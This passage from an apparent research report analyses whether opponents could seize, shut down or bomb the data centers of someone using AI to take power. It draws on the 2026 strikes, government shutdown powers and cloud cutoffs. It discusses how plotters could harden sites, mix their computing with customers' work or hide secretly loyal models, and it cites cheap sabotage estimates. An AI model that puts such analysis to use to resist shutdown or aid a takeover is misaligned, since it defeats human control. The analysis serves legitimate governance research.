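| Its own gas turbines | As long as the grid or stored fuel can take over | Years |
| Cooling equipment | Minutes | Weeks to months |
| Fibre links | Indefinitely, but of no use to anyone outside | Hours to days |
| Staff | Days to weeks | Weeks or more |
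| Spare parts | Months to years, with declining output | Depends on the supply of chips |

### How much damage stops a site

A fire in South Korea shows what can happen when a site loses more than its grid supply. On 26 September 2025, batteries caught fire while workers were moving them at the government's main data center in Daejeon. An early count found 647 government computer systems in the building. The fire damaged 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551, about 85 per cent of the total, as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*.

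The air conditioning was working again within two days, but the computer systems took much longer. After 21 days the government had restored 357 of the 709 systems it now counted, including 78 per cent of the most important class and 41 per cent of the least important, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. By day 50, 696 were back, according to the same newspaper's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. The last systems returned after 95 days, some of them at another data center in Daegu. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that officials permanently lost the files on their shared drive, which had no backup.

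An AI site would recover differently from the Korean center, which ran hundreds of separate services, each with its own data and dependencies. A power seeker might need only many copies of one model, on any machines that still worked. A backup of the weights stored elsewhere would prevent the kind of permanent loss the officials suffered. But burned accelerators are harder to replace than ordinary government servers, because so many buyers want new accelerators.

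Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI visited an AI data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that a deliberate attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. The report redacts the attack methods.

The estimate combines the opinions of unnamed people, and nobody has tested it. A special forces operator estimated that a strike on one key component would cost under $20,000. Asked about the downtime, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." The downtime estimate deserves more weight, because someone responsible for protecting a site has little reason to exaggerate how badly an attack would hurt it. Still, it was an off-the-cuff answer about a single site, and the redactions prevent outside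 engineers from checking either figure. Harris and Harris are also arguing for a new, more secure generation of data centers, and they say that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

If they are right, opponents could disable an unprepared site very cheaply, which supports the objection. But a power seeker who read the same report could make those cheap additions before starting. Harris and Harris also note that special government authority could considerably shorten the wait for key components, which would help a head of state most.

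### Gas, nuclear and solar power on site

Developers who can't wait years for a grid connection increasingly bring their own power. Song and colleagues report that the grid operator PJM has planned a faster route for customers who do this, and that Ireland has required it of new data centers above a certain size since December 2025. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron has ordered seven large gas turbines to supply Microsoft under a twenty-year agreement.

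A site with its own gas turbines keeps running when the utility disconnects it, but it needs a pipeline. If the turbines turn half of the fuel's energy into electricity, a 1 GW site burns nearly 5 million cubic metres of gas a day. That is far too much to store in ordinary tanks, but liquefying the gas shrinks it about 600-fold, so a large insulated tank could hold several days' supply. Without such a tank, closing the pipeline stops the turbines almost at once, and the site has to run on whatever diesel it has. The turbines are also harder to replace than grid power, which can come from any power station that still works. On-site gas makes a site harder to cut off mainly when the site also keeps its grid connection, because opponents then have to cut off both gas and grid power.

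Nuclear power would let a data center run much longer without new fuel, since a reactor typically goes 18 to 24 months between refuellings. Cutting off the fuel would be pointless in a crisis that lasts weeks. But a reactor is more conspicuous than a data center, takes many years to build and needs skilled operators. Most large reactors also rely on the grid for backup power to their safety systems and normally shut down if they lose it, so a nuclear-powered data center may still depend on the grid.

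Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but a large data center would need a great many of them. In a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output averaged over the year, so a site that draws 1 GW around the clock needs 4 GW of panels. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover 80 square kilometres, more than the area of Manhattan. Getting through a 16-hour winter night would take 16 GWh of batteries, and a run of cloudy days would take several times that. The 0.35 MW installation with 10,000 agents needs only about three hectares of panels and 5.6 MWh of batteries, which would fit in a few shipping containers.

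## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

Until 2026, estimates of how long an attack would close a data center were based on accidents and expert opinion. That year the combatants in two wars bombed data centers, which provided more direct evidence. The table lists the main strikes by local date.

| Date | Site | Weapon | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Drones | Services still not restored in September, some data lost |
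| 2 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | Drone that struck nearby | Repair forecast of several months |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah center, Tehran | Missile | Building destroyed |
| By 23 March | Amazon region, Bahrain | Drones | Renewed disruption |
| 1 April | Site linked to Amazon, Bahrain | Unknown | Fire, temporary disruption |
| 6 April | Sharif University, Tehran | Air strike | Servers and research data destroyed |
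| 21 July | Amazon site, Bahrain | Missiles | Extensive damage, region offline in September |
| Late September | At least six sites, Ukraine | Unknown | Internet outages |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Drones | Complete halt |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Drones | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Drones | Complete halt |
| Mid-October | Sberbank site under construction | Drones | Unknown |

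### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against American allies in the Gulf. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has a group of data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain. AWS calls each group a region and divides it into "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up.

On 1 March, objects struck one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. According to 404 Media, AWS gave the time as about 4:30 a.m. Pacific, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because someone read the Pacific time as local. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. With the generators off,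 stored diesel couldn't power the site, so its reserve time was effectively zero.

A second UAE zone then lost power. The first sign of trouble in Bahrain came at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, according to the AWS posts in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That was 08:56 in Bahrain but still 1 March on the American west coast, which may be why many accounts give that date for all three strikes.

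AWS soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another drone had struck near one of its facilities in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage. RUSI identifies the drones in the UAE as Shaheds, which are usually thought to cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* counts 25 AWS services interrupted and 34 more affected. Many customers had prepared for the loss of one zone by keeping a backup in another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two of the three UAE zones at once defeated those plans.

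AWS at first underestimated the damage. Within 16 hours on 2 and 3 March, its forecast for Bahrain's recovery went from "many hours" to at least a day, and then to "prolonged". On 30 April it said that repairs in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports that AWS still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted that week and had stopped billing customers in the region.

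### The later strikes on Bahrain

Reports disagree about when Iran struck Bahrain again. On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region and that it was helping customers move elsewhere (Bensinger (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). Amazon did not say what time the attack happened or how much damage it did, if any, so this may have been another near miss.

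The next strike came on 1 April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) said they would target American technology companies. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had set fire to a company's premises, but didn't name the company. According to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026), a source told the Financial Times that it was Amazon's cloud operation. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the building was the headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company that manages AWS systems there.

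On 21 July the IRGC said that it had destroyed Amazon's central hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Amazon declined to comment, but that satellite images showed extensive damage. Goldman calls this the second attack on the site and dates the first to 30 April. The date is almost certainly a mistake, because AWS posted its repair forecast that day, and an Amazon spokesperson said that the forecast concerned the damage from March.

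Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days. This probably means only that AWS closed its public notice, because nine days later AWS was still forecasting months of repairs.

AWS gave its fullest account of the losses on 15 September. It could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only in the first UAE zone to be hit, according to the copy of its statement in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore anything kept only in Bahrain, where damage across several zones exceeded what it had designed its services to withstand. Most UAE customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the equipment in the UAE and promised news about restoring services there "in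 the coming months".

By then the UAE outage had lasted more than six months. Harris and Harris estimated that a cheap attack could close a large site for that long, and the outage makes their estimate much more credible. But the six months include more than repair time, because Iran kept hitting Bahrain and Amazon had little reason to rush new equipment into a region where missiles might destroy it.

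### Strikes on Iran's own computing

Iran lost data centers too. On 11 March a missile destroyed the digital security center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post, which calls the building a data center, reported that the bank pays most of the salaries of the armed forces and the IRGC, and expected the strike to stop those payments temporarily. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank the day before, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the missile caused.

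Goldman writes that the United States attacked one Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes, but doesn't name it. It may have been the computing center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The president of Sharif University (2026) wrote in an open letter that a "direct US-Israeli airstrike" on 6 April had destroyed servers and research data built up over decades. The center also supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). A professor told AP that all the university's web services were down (*Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026).

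### Russia and Ukraine

In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and equipment owned by the country's big telecoms companies. One strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Ukraine retaliated in October with drone attacks, mainly on Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and a large cloud business.

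The first drones hit a Yandex data center in Sasovo on the night of 7 October. The site caught fire and stopped working. Antoniuk reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70 per cent of normal. Yandex moved work to its other sites, which were running normally, but warned customers they might not be able to set up new machines. On 9 October the company said another strike had completely disabled several modules of its Kaluga data center, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). A third site, near Vladimir, shut down on 11 October.

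*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russians had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments. Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, reportedly stopped working in some homes. The company's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, but Yandex hasn't disclosed how many lost service. After the third strike, Yandex advised customers not to rely solely on switching between parts of its cloud, and three rival providers agreed to help them move. Yandex also rewrote its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes.

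The rivals may not be much safer. Drones soon hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. They also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte, whose parent company owns VK Cloud, one of the three providers. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reported on 23 October that payments, navigation and cloud services were still failing, and that experts thought repairs could take months or years.

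Amazon's customers could move to dozens of regions on other continents, but Yandex had only five or six data centers, and the drones disabled at least half of them in four days. A power seeker with only a few large sites would be more like Yandex than Amazon. Even so, the sites that Ukraine didn't hit kept running, and any one of them could probably house the few racks that 10,000 coding agents need.

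### Did Russia lose chips it can't replace?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin argues that the October strikes will probably set back Russian AI. Ukraine hit the data centers that held Yandex's three supercomputers. These supercomputers run on A100s, older NVIDIA accelerators that Russia can't easily replace because of American export controls.

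This is plausible, but it depends on whether the chips were destroyed, and Yandex hasn't disclosed whether any of its supercomputers were damaged. A data center can shut down from a loss of power or cooling while its chips are unharmed. If the chips survived, the company could move them to another building within weeks or months. If fire or water ruined them, it would have to get around export controls to replace them, which could take much longer.

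The sites were also small by the standards of frontier AI, with a combined capacity of about 115 MW, less than a tenth of what the computers at Colossus 2 can draw. They ran ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, and cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The strikes very likely interrupted some Russian AI work, but there isn't enough evidence to say they caused a lasting setback.

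If the chips are gone, Russia's case matters mostly for rulers whose countries can't buy accelerators openly. How quickly they could replace the chips would depend on smuggling or domestic factories, so each successful strike would set them back more than it would an American president.

### How far the strikes bear on a bid for power

The strikes support part of premise 3, that opponents can disable the power seeker's sites. Drones that cost far less than the buildings they hit disabled unprotected data centers for weeks in Russia and for months in the Gulf. Neither backup generators nor a second site nearby prevented this.

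These attacks also count against the idea that nuclear weapons protect a power seeker's data centers from foreign attack. Ukraine struck inside Russia, and Iran struck an American company's property in a country allied with the United States. But all of these countries were already at war. Foreign governments that wanted to stop a usurper in a nuclear-armed state would have to start the fighting, which is a much harder decision.

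It is also unclear whether the attackers hit the computing they cared about. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings it struck. RUSI suggests that Iran meant to harm the Gulf states and American companies, and to disrupt daily life, as much as to weaken anyone's armed forces. Opponents of a power seeker would need better information about which buildings to hit, because disrupting the public's banking wouldn't stop the AI running the coup.

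Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced bot activity on social media. That would have been evidence that bombing can interrupt a propaganda operation, but Martin notes that others soon disputed his claim.

Most of the targets were ordinary cloud sites. None was a giant campus for training frontier models, although the IRGC threatened one, the Stargate project in Abu Dhabi, in April. Nobody was using AI to seize a state, so the strikes are weak evidence for premise 4. They show that repairs can take months, but they don't show that an AI-enabled coup would last long enough for its opponents to strike, or that the plotters would have nowhere else to run their models.

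### Whether a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict lets an attacker strike an object that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An army's own data center easily qualifies. A data center that serves only civilians is protected under the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military objects from civilian ones. Many cloud sites may serve both military and civilian users. According to RUSI's analysis, such a dual-use site can be a lawful target if the attack meets certain criteria.

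Iran made roughly this claim. According to Goldman, the IRGC said after the July strike that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and AWS hosts the American military's Maven Smart System. Russia likewise claimed that Ukraine's armed forces used the data centers it attacked.

The main objection is that a contract with a company doesn't make every building the company owns a military target. The attacker needs evidence about the particular site, which is hard to get because cloud providers don't publish their client lists or where they do each client's work. The work can also move to another region before the missile arrives. RUSI reports that the IRGC told state media its early attacks were meant to find out what role the sites played in supporting enemy forces. But an attacker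 is supposed to verify a target before striking it.

Under the principle of proportionality, an attack on a military target can still be unlawful if it does too much harm to civilians. RUSI counts outages, lost data and damage to other essential services as possible harm, even when the strike itself hurts nobody. On this view, military use of the Gulf sites would not necessarily have justified the attacks.

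Zelensky defended the strikes on Russian data centers differently, saying "We always respond in kind." But retaliation doesn't make a civilian building a military target, so the Yandex strikes need a separate justification. The Sasovo strike may have one, because the data center there is inside a machine-tool plant, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). The plant could be a military target if it supplies arms makers.

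The strike on Sharif raises a similar dispute. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, and the United States, the European Union and Britain had sanctioned Sharif over accusations that it worked with military and nuclear bodies. But The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that deliberately attacking an educational institution could be a war crime.

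These rules could help a power seeker whose opponents try to obey them. AI is harder to bomb lawfully when it runs in the same buildings as hospital records and payment systems. The opponents would also have to explain the resulting outages to the people they were trying to rescue.

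## Seizure or shutdown by a government, and who could order it

On its own territory, a government can send police into a data center, have the utility disconnect it, or order the owner to switch a model off, all of which are less destructive than an air strike. Premise 3 is most likely to hold in this case, because the state has the police, the courts and some control over the power lines. But the power seeker may be someone within the state.

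### What seizure, shutdown and destruction leave behind

In a seizure, officers take over a site in working order. In a shutdown, the site or one of its models stops running but stays with its owner. If a site is destroyed, nobody can use it.

The choice between seizing and destroying chips matters most in a contest where both sides have them. Suppose the leaders of an AI company control 100,000 accelerators and their opponents control 50,000. If the opponents destroy half of the company's chips, each side has 50,000. If they seize that half instead, they have 100,000 to the company's 50,000. Seizure also preserves evidence. Logs on the captured machines may contain a record of what the plotters were doing, which could persuade a court or a general who hasn't chosen a side.

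| Method | Who has the machines | Model weights on site | Time to reverse | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The state | The state gets a copy, unless the owner encrypted or erased them | As long as the state likes | Keep their service if the operators cooperate |
| Shutdown of a whole site | The owner | Stay with the owner | Hours to days | Lose their service |
| Shutdown of one model | The owner, who can use them for other work | Stay with the owner | Hours to days | Lose only that model |
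| Destruction | Nobody | Gone, though copies may exist elsewhere | Months to years | Lose their service and perhaps their data |

A shutdown is the easiest option to order, but also the easiest for the owner to undo. If a government cuts the power without sending anyone inside, it may stop very little at first, because the site can keep running on its stored diesel.

### An order that took two models offline

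Anthropic suspended two leading models after receiving a letter from the US government on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

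Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the problem minor and objected publicly, but complied. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned the next day.

So a government can take a leading model away from the public within hours, without anyone entering a building. But the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it, and leaders in the middle of a coup might not obey. It also applied only to foreign nationals, so an American executive using the model to plot inside the company could apparently have continued lawfully. And the order didn't stop the machines, since Anthropic's other models kept running.

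Even in this case, it was unclear who was in charge. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a decision that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised among themselves.

### The legal powers

The June order used export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of those controls against frontier models. Export controls normally govern what foreigners may buy or use, so they are poorly suited to stopping a domestic plot.

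The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president deem a domestic company's product so essential to national security that the government can compel the company to meet defence needs, as PPC Land explains. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. But its main purpose is to get companies to produce things, not to shut down data centers. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

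Emergency powers go further, though it is unclear how far. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind, so it may not cover a data center. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home to put down a rebellion.

Courts can also block a seizure that exceeds the president's powers. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills.

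Ordinary criminal law may be more useful than any of these against plotters in a company. With a judge's warrant, police can search a building, take computers as evidence and arrest the people running them. But they first need evidence of a crime, which careful plotters would try not to leave.

Apart from state police and state courts, nearly everyone who could use these powers works for the president, so powers that are strong against a company would be of little use against the president.

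### Company leaders

Company leaders seem the easiest power seekers to stop, because the state can send officers, cut the power and order the staff out. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he knows of no arms maker that has used its own weapons to seize power. Arms makers needed soldiers to operate their weapons, and several rival manufacturers would have had to collude. He worries that AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers and one dominant AI developer might design most of them.

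Until that happens, the leaders have to keep their plan secret, which Davidson thinks would be hard. Someone might test a stored copy of the model five years later with better methods and discover its secret loyalty. Employees might find it sooner, or find the training data that created it. The loyalty would also have to carry over into hundreds of different military systems, which contractors and the armed forces would inspect. The state could therefore discover the plot while the company is still defenceless.

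If the plot passes all of them, though, the disloyal AI is already in the army's weapons and may be running on the army's computers. Seizing the company's data centers would come too late, and the government would have to switch off part of its own armed forces.

Neither Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups nor the AXRP interview discusses seizing a data center, cutting off its power or destroying it. The report's closest proposal is to give autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people would control and that would not depend on the AI's judgement.

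The omission matters in one of the report's scenarios, in which a company automates its own workforce, makes trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones, which neutralise military and government leaders. Forethought says the government might act too late because antitrust cases can take many years, some countries allow monopolies that don't behave anticompetitively, and the company could hide its size behind subsidiaries while lobbying for delay.

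These are good reasons to expect a slow lawsuit, but they don't explain why officials who feared a private robot army would rely on a lawsuit when they could send troops to the company's data centers. The scenario works only if officials see the company as merely too big until the drones exist. That is possible, because a profitable company with many factories isn't breaking the law, but Forethought doesn't argue for it.

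### A head of state

A head of state doesn't need the same secrecy. Davidson points out that an executive coup happens in plain sight, so there may be no discovery that sends the police to a data center. He thinks current American law might even allow military robots that simply obey the president as commander-in-chief, although this would go against the clear intention of the Constitution.

If the power seeker is the head of state, who commands the police and the army, other people would have to shut down the data centers. Courts could rule that a president is using a data center illegally, as the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had seized the steel mills illegally. Truman chose to obey, but a president who refused would be hard to compel, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

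Congress can withhold funding, demand documents and impeach. Those powers work best before the robots are in service, because afterwards Congress would need an armed force to enforce its vote.

State governments are better placed to act physically. Every large American data center is in a state with its own police, prosecutors and utility regulators, and the governor could try to close it. The president could respond by taking command of that state's National Guard and arguing that federal law overrides the governor's order. A governor would have a better chance of closing a commercial data center than one on a military base, where the state has little authority.

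The company's technicians could switch the machines off if they work at the site and are willing to risk arrest. Foreign states could attack the data centers, or cut off any computing hosted on their own territory.

All of these opponents have a legitimacy problem. An official who disconnects an elected president's data center is probably breaking the law, and much of the public may see the official as the one staging a coup. Venezuelan military officers detained President Hugo Chávez in April 2002, but he was back in office within two days and remained president until his death in 2013.

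In China, the state's tools for controlling AI companies also protect its leader. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing uses security reviews, model registration and control over the allocation of computing, among other means, to steer AI companies without formally seizing them. A Chinese company executive with political ambitions would probably not keep a data center for long. But Davidson considers China and Russia at very large risk of a coup by their own leaders, because those leaders have already completed at least half of the usual steps.

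### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

A dispute in February 2026 tested whether an AI company can refuse its own government. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Both would be useful to a president trying to hold on to power illegitimately.

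Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that officials gave the company until that Friday to accept their terms. If it refused, they might declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software anyway. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. The company had some leverage, because *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits a wall* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Claude was then the only major chatbot approved for classified work.

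Anthropic didn't give in, and on the Friday Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Nguyen (2026), in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes him as saying the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. A serious argument for his position is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, so it is odd for the supplier to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out.

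The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter plainly covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

Anthropic kept its two exclusions but lost military business, while the department punished the company but didn't carry out its threat to take the software. The government's greatest advantage was probably that other suppliers existed. Anthropic says the department had announced that it would contract only with AI companies that accepted any lawful use. One company's refusal therefore does little to restrain a head of state unless its competitors also refuse or have much worse models.

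This weakens Forethought's proposal to write limits on use into government contracts. Forethought reasons that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own, but in February the government didn't have to, because it could threaten to compel the supplier and look for another one.

But the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. According to the Cairo Review, reports by early June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The order that took Mythos and Fable offline came days later.

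Nobody threatened a data center in either episode, so they are only indirect evidence about seizing one. But they suggest that the American government has quick ways to hurt an AI company, while the company's main leverage is withholding something the government may be able to buy elsewhere.

### An outside group

An outside group rarely owns a site worth seizing, but if it runs 10,000 agents on a few racks in a rented room, police with a warrant can remove them. This harms almost no bystanders, and the group has no president or famous founder to tell the police to stand aside. If the group rents its computing power, the provider may cut it off before the police arrive.

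The difficulty is finding such a small installation. Premise 3 holds easily against an outside group, but premise 2 often doesn't.

### What a shutdown costs everyone else

A government with the authority to close a site may still hesitate because of who else uses it. Anthropic complained that the June order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Many of them could switch to another model, which they couldn't have done if the government had cut power to every site that served them.

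The harm from such a cutoff is likely to grow. Anthropic has announced one partnership to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and another to build products for healthcare, finance and the public sector. A shutdown would only inconvenience customers that have a second supplier or can return to older software, but it could delay treatment and payments for the rest. The strikes on ordinary cloud sites disrupted banking and other services in a similar way.

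The armed forces may depend on the same machines, so an officer who helps to close a site might also switch off the military's own intelligence analysis or cyber defences, perhaps while a foreign rival is looking for a weakness to exploit.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier AI company, argues that even a credible threat of nationalisation would make investors lower their valuations of the whole industry. The losses would spread to the biggest cloud firms, because AI companies have promised to buy vast amounts of computing from them.

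Cutting off a whole building does the most harm to bystanders for the least gain. Seizure can do much less harm, because officers can stop the plotters' computing work and leave a hospital's running if technicians help them tell the two apart. Company leaders can make this harder by mixing their own work with their customers', which they may already do for ordinary business reasons.

Once officials are sure that a coup is under way, a few days of failed payments will seem minor by comparison. The harm a shutdown would do to bystanders protects a power seeker mainly while officials are still unsure, which may be most of the time before the coup.

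### Whether a seized AI company still works

A government that seizes a data center gets the buildings, the chips and perhaps the weights, but not the cooperation of the staff. In a thought experiment, jhallard follows an AI company as the government gradually takes control. People stop working late, though nobody organises a strike, and a modified model takes twice as long as usual to deliver. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their colleagues have to take over systems they don't fully understand. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

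The chips are easier to reuse. jhallard expects that another developer with people who can run a seized data center could put it to work within weeks. But much of a leading company's success depends on knowledge that its researchers have never written down.

This is a real obstacle for a head of state who needs the best model in the world. It matters much less to one who wants to read the population's messages, because running a finished model takes a few competent engineers and no research team. jhallard calls a captured model a depreciating asset, since competitors overtake it within a quarter and hobbyists may be able to run something better within a year. But the captured model would still sort messages as well as it did when it was seized.

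The model might refuse to do the work. In the thought experiment, Claude won't sort what look like intercepted emails and calls, because it can't rule out domestic surveillance. The government eventually forces the company to train the refusals out. A head of state with the weights and a few willing specialists might be able to train them out without the company.

Opponents who seize a site from plotting executives have an easier task, since they only need to stop the plot. If they also want to use the captured AI, they have to consider that it may be secretly loyal to the executives. Running a competitor's model on the captured chips would be safer. Davidson similarly suggests that in peacetime, AI systems from two independent developers should audit each other for secret loyalties.

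Staff may not remain an obstacle for long, because every leading developer is trying to automate its research. jhallard contrasts a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that depends on 15 executives, whom a government can pressure or replace much more easily. Automation would also help executives who were plotting a coup. Davidson observes that if a company told its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the plan would soon leak, but this safeguard disappears if AI has replaced those employees.

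## Rented and foreign-hosted computing and who can cut it off

A power seeker who rents computing can lose it without anyone entering a data center. The company that owns the machines can close the account, and the host state (the state where the data center is located) can order the company to do so. Premise 3 then requires only a company or foreign government willing to cut off service.

### The layers at which a cutoff can happen

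A tenant depends on several parties. The AI developer grants access to the model, unless the tenant has the weights. The cloud provider runs the account. Chipmakers and exporting countries decide who gets new accelerators, spare parts and software updates. A telecoms or satellite company carries the traffic. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who decides | How fast it works after the decision | Usual warning |
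|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The AI developer, or a government that gives it orders | Minutes to hours | Little or none |
| Cloud account | The provider, often because of sanctions or its own terms of service | Minutes to hours | From none to several weeks |
| Chip supply | Exporting governments and chipmakers | At once for new chips, years for those already running | Often months of public debate |
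| Servicing | Chipmakers, server makers and exporting governments | Months to years | Often weeks or more |
| Network | The telecoms or satellite company | Seconds to hours | Often none |
| Host state | Its government and courts | Hours in an emergency, months in an ordinary lawsuit | Depends on the procedure |

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 shows how quickly users can lose a model. A bill in Congress would give the government a more direct power to shut models off. James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or shut off a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. Like the government's existing powers, this one would threaten executives plotting to seize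 power much more than a president doing the same.

The US government has been more cautious about restricting servicing. On 31 May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, reminded exporters that they need licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad (BIS, 2026). However, its guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

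### Two customers that Microsoft cut off

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (Associated Press, 2025) notes that the agency's reporters had described the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure earlier that year, so the unit had some warning even before the review.

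An extract from The Guardian in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of a Dutch data center within days of the first article, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's cutoff came 50 days after the article, so it probably deprived the unit of some AI tools and a convenient supplier but not of its recordings.

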